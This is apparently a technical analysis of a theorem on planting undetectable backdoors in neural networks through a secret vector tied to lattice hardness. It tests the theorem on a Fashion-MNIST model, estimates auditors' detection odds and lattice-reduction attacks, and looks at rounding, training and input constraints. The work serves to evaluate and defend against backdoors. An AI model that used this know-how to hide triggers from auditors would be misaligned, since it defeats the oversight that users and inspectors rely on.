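The group also asked AI companies to disclose which systems they had tried and failed to break, and how much effort they had put into each. The evidence that lattice problems are hard at polynomial approximation factors has always consisted mainly of failed attacks, which other researchers can take into account only if they are published.

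## What the theorem says about a network of a given size

Even if lattice problems stay hard, the 2026 theorem on hidden abilities describes only networks that grow without bound. Its formula for the strength of the secret also contains constants that nobody has worked out. Ignoring these constants gives a rough idea of what the theorem means for a particular network.

### The Fashion-MNIST model

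Bogdanov and colleagues tried their construction on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothes in ten categories. Each picture has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with values from 0 to 255. They trained a network to turn the pictures into embeddings, using a frozen matrix with 256 rows as the first layer and leaky ReLUs with slope 0.01 as the activations. To keep the condition numbers of the later matrices small, they penalized columns that were not perpendicular to each other or did not have length 1.

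A linear classifier using the embeddings reached about 89% accuracy on the test pictures, while purely linear models reach at most about 84%. A network built to meet the theorem's conditions can therefore learn something useful, at least on an easy task.

They then added a large multiple of the secret to a picture of an ankle boot. Adding it to the original pictures would have pushed black and white pixels out of range, so they first made the pictures greyer, which lowered the accuracy to about 86.5%. They report that the embeddings of a picture and its altered version can be "orders of magnitude" closer than those of other pictures in the same category, but give no measured distances.

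The theorem does not account for a gap of that size. With $n = 784$ and $m = 256$, $2^{n/m}$ is only 8.4. Dividing by $\sqrt{nm} = 448$ leaves a strength of 0.019, even before any loss in the later layers.

For an honestly generated matrix of this size, there are sign vectors that change each first-layer coordinate by at most about 4, so the whole output moves by a distance of about 39. A secret of the same quality would be useless, because anyone can raise a single pixel by one grey level, which moves the output by only about 16.

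Even when each output distance is divided by the input distance, the secret gives no advantage over an algorithm that Bogdanov and colleagues analysed in 2025. The algorithm takes a random solution of $Ax = 0$, scales it to fill the allowed range and rounds the entries to whole numbers. If pixels can differ by up to 255, it gives two inputs about 2,200 apart whose outputs are about 130 apart, a ratio of 0.06. The secret's ratio is 39/28, or about 1.4.

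To get a gap of several orders of magnitude, the trainer has to plant a vector far better than any in an honest matrix. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical guarantee does not cover such a vector, and they leave the exact total variation distance at concrete sizes to future work.

### The same pictures with 28 rows

Compressing the pictures more makes the formula far more favourable. With $m = 28$, $2^{n/m}$ is about 270 million, and dividing by $\sqrt{nm} = 148$ leaves a strength of about 1.8 million. The later layers quickly use this up, even if their weight matrices cause no distortion:

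| Leaky ReLU layers with slope 0.01 | Strength |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18,000 |
| 2 | 180 |
| 3 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.018 |

A value below 1 means the theorem proves no advantage, although the trainer may still have one. The factor of 100 lost per layer is a worst case, in which every coordinate is negative. The formula also compares the trainer's worst input with the outsiders' best pair. A slope of 0.5 would reduce the loss over four layers to a factor of 16 and leave a strength of about 110,000.

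The paper's example of exponential strength also uses $m = \sqrt n$, with $n^{1/4}$ layers. At slope 0.01, its strength passes 1 at about 3,700 inputs if the later matrices cause no distortion, and at about 66,000 inputs if their condition numbers are as large as the example permits.

The bound on detection is also weak, since $\sqrt{m/n}$ is about 0.19. Putting actual numbers into the proof's inequalities gives a total variation distance of at most about 0.22, provided the trainer accepts a secret 2.5 times weaker than $2^{-n/m}$ suggests. An auditor with unlimited computing power might then correctly tell honest networks from doctored ones 61% of the time. The simple test that adds up the squared weights is right about 52.7% of the time, an advantage of 5%. Reducing even that advantage below 1% would require $n$ to be about 800 times $m$.

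### What lattice reduction finds

The figure of 1.8 million depends on the assumption that outsiders cannot find two inputs whose first-layer outputs are much less than 1 apart. The proof does not support this assumption for a matrix with 28 rows. In the direct reduction by Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, the worst-case lattice has as many dimensions as the matrix has rows, and an ordinary computer can solve SVP exactly in 28 dimensions.

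The security of a network this small therefore depends on how well actual attacks work. The estimates below are back-of-the-envelope calculations, not published results.

An outsider picks $k$ of the 784 columns, sets the other entries of $x$ to zero and considers all vectors

$$(x,\; W\!Ax)$$

for whole-number $x$ and a fixed weight $W$. They form a $k$-dimensional lattice whose basis vectors span a volume of about $(W\sqrt k)^m$. A short vector in this lattice has small entries in $x$ and an even smaller $Ax$. By the rule of thumb from Gama and Nguyen's experiments, LLL finds one of length about

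$$1.022^k\,(W\sqrt k)^{m/k}.$$

She increases $W$ until this length reaches $80\sqrt k$. Typical entries of $x$ are then around 80, and nearly all lie between −255 and 255. The length of $Ax$ is about $80\sqrt m/W$. Judging by the experiments, block reduction with blocks of 20 gives about 1.013 instead of 1.022.

| Method, $n = 784$ and $m = 28$ | Columns used | Length of $Ax$ |
|---|---|---|
| The trainer's secret | 784 | $6\cdot10^{-7}$ |
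| LLL | about 160 | $2\cdot10^{-5}$ |
| Block reduction, blocks of 20 | about 280 | $2\cdot10^{-12}$ |

LLL alone comes within a factor of about 30 of what the secret achieves. Block reduction with blocks this small runs on an ordinary computer and gets more than 100,000 times closer than the secret does. At this size, the trainer has no advantage over someone with standard lattice software.

The wide range of pixel values greatly helps the attacker. Doubling the range would bring LLL's result about 25 times closer to zero and block reduction's about 500 times closer. It would bring the results of the greedy and rounding algorithms in the 2025 paper only about 2 times closer.

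The trainer does better with larger pictures. With 28 rows, the same estimates suggest that the secret outperforms LLL from about 650 pixels and lattice reduction with blocks of 20 from about 1,300. Outperforming reduction with blocks of 400, roughly the size needed to attack ML-KEM-512, takes about 5,400 pixels, or a 74 × 74 picture. But outsiders could still get far below a distance of 1, so the theorem's formula would greatly overstate the strength.

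Keeping outsiders above 1 takes more rows, about 360 against blocks of 400. A network with 400 rows and 40,000 pixels (200 × 200) would leave some margin. The formula then gives a strength of about $3\cdot10^{26}$, or $3\cdot10^{18}$ after four layers with slope 0.01, and the squared-weights test has an advantage of 2.8%. These sizes are based on how much computation known attacks require. The reduction is too loose to establish them.

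### Tests of how hard near-collisions are to find

Bogdanov and colleagues also ran four algorithms on single matrices with $n = 100$ and a planted secret, allowing only the entries −1, 0 and 1. One picked the shortest column. Two were the greedy and rounding algorithms from 2025, for which they took the best of 100 runs. The fourth was LLL, which they tested separately on smaller matrices.

| Rows | Secret | Shortest column | Greedy | Rounding |
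|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.6\cdot10^{-10}$ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $2.6\cdot10^{-10}$ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | $3.3\cdot10^{-10}$ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The values appear to be the length of $Az$ divided by both $\sqrt n$ and the length of $z$, since the shortest of 100 columns with ten Gaussian entries has a length of about 1.5. The secret's value is smaller than the best value from the three algorithms by a factor of 200 to 400 million. Bogdanov and colleagues estimate the strength at roughly $10^9$ and conclude that the theorem is, if anything, conservative.

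The experiment, however, tests a different situation from the theorem's. With ten rows, the expected number of equally good sign vectors in an honest matrix is below $10^{-60}$. An algorithm with unlimited time could therefore distinguish the planted matrices from honest ones almost perfectly. The security proof also fails here, because it relies on an attacker who succeeds on planted matrices also succeeding on honest ones.

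The paper suggests that efficient tests may still be unable to detect such secrets. As evidence, it reports that the rows of a planted matrix pass a standard test of normality. But that test measures each row's skewness and tail weight, which planting hardly changes.

The LLL result matters most because an extremely good secret corresponds to an unusually short lattice vector. In tests with $n$ up to 50 and $n = \tfrac{10}{3}m$, LLL failed to find the secret when $\kappa$ was at least $10^{-m/3}$, where $\kappa\sqrt n$ is the limit on each coordinate of $Az$. At larger $n$, rounding errors are expected to defeat LLL whatever the value of $\kappa$.

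That expectation seems too optimistic. An attacker can scale the weights up to whole numbers and run LLL exactly. For the matrix with 30 rows in the table, the secret corresponds to a lattice vector of length about 10, while vectors in other directions should have lengths of about 1,200. In 100 dimensions, LLL's output is usually less than ten times longer than the shortest vector, so LLL should find the secret. By the same reasoning, LLL should also succeed in some of the smaller tests reported as failures. Repeating those tests with exact arithmetic would show whether this prediction or the reported result is right.

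### Rounded weights

The theorem treats weights as real numbers. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the calculations also work if the number of bits per weight grows polynomially with $n$, but in deployed models that number is fixed.

In the example with 28 rows, the secret changes each first-layer coordinate by at most about $10^{-7}$. Rounding the weights to the common 32-bit format adds an error of about $7\cdot10^{-7}$. Rounding them to bfloat16, a 16-bit format popular for large models, adds about 0.05, which removes nearly all of the advantage. Rounding during the computation adds further error, since 32-bit numbers around 3,000 are 0.0002 apart. A strength of $10^{26}$ would need around 100 bits per weight.

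Rounding does not weaken the concealment, because rounding honest and doctored weights in the same way cannot make them easier to tell apart. The proof that outsiders cannot find near-collisions also holds for 32-bit weights, where the rounding errors are far below the distances it rules out. With bfloat16 and pixel values up to 255, the errors exceed those distances and the proof fails.

A trainer could try to restore the secret by adjusting the last digits of a few rounded weights until each row almost cancels along $z$ again. The theorem does not establish whether an auditor could detect these adjustments.

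### A trained first layer

If training changes the first layer, the proof that the secret works no longer holds. Independent changes of only 0.01 per weight would move each coordinate of $Az$ by about 0.28 at $n = 784$. The concealment proof still holds if the training procedure does not use $z$, because the procedure then handles honest and doctored matrices in the same way. The theorem proves nothing about outsiders in this case, because the known hardness results do not cover trained matrices.

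The trainer could protect the secret by removing the part along $z$ from every update. But then training would depend on the secret, and neither the concealment nor the security proof would apply. Someone who obtained the initial weights could subtract them from the final ones and look for a direction in which nothing had changed.

The authors avoid these problems by freezing the layer.

### Layers that discard information

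Ordinary ReLU, pooling and a final layer with one score per class all violate the theorem's condition on the later layers. The secret still works in a network that uses them, because that part of the proof needs only an upper limit on how much the later layers stretch distances. The proof of security against outsiders fails, and its conclusion is also false if someone can easily find two pictures that such a layer maps to the same output.

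Bogdanov and colleagues chose an embedding model for this reason. The linear classifier they used to measure accuracy reduces each embedding to ten scores, so the guarantee covers the embeddings but not the predicted categories.

### Inputs that must look natural

Outsiders may submit any pair of whole-number inputs in the allowed range. If a service accepts only realistic pictures, their task becomes harder, so the proof against them still holds. The theorem does not establish whether such a service would accept the trainer's altered input.

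A change of one grey level per pixel is invisible, but it can lower a black pixel's value from 0 to −1. If the service replaces −1 with 0, the change to the picture is no longer exactly $z$. With 200 such pixels, each first-layer coordinate shifts by about 14, which wipes out the effect of the secret. Making the pictures greyer, as in the paper, avoids this only if the trainer controls the original picture or finds one without extreme values. Resizing or compressing pictures before they reach the network can cause similar errors.

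Text is already discrete, as the theorem requires, but a common encoding represents each word as a list of zeros with a single 1. Adding 1 or −1 to every entry gives a list that corresponds to no word, so the trainer could not type the altered input into a chat window.
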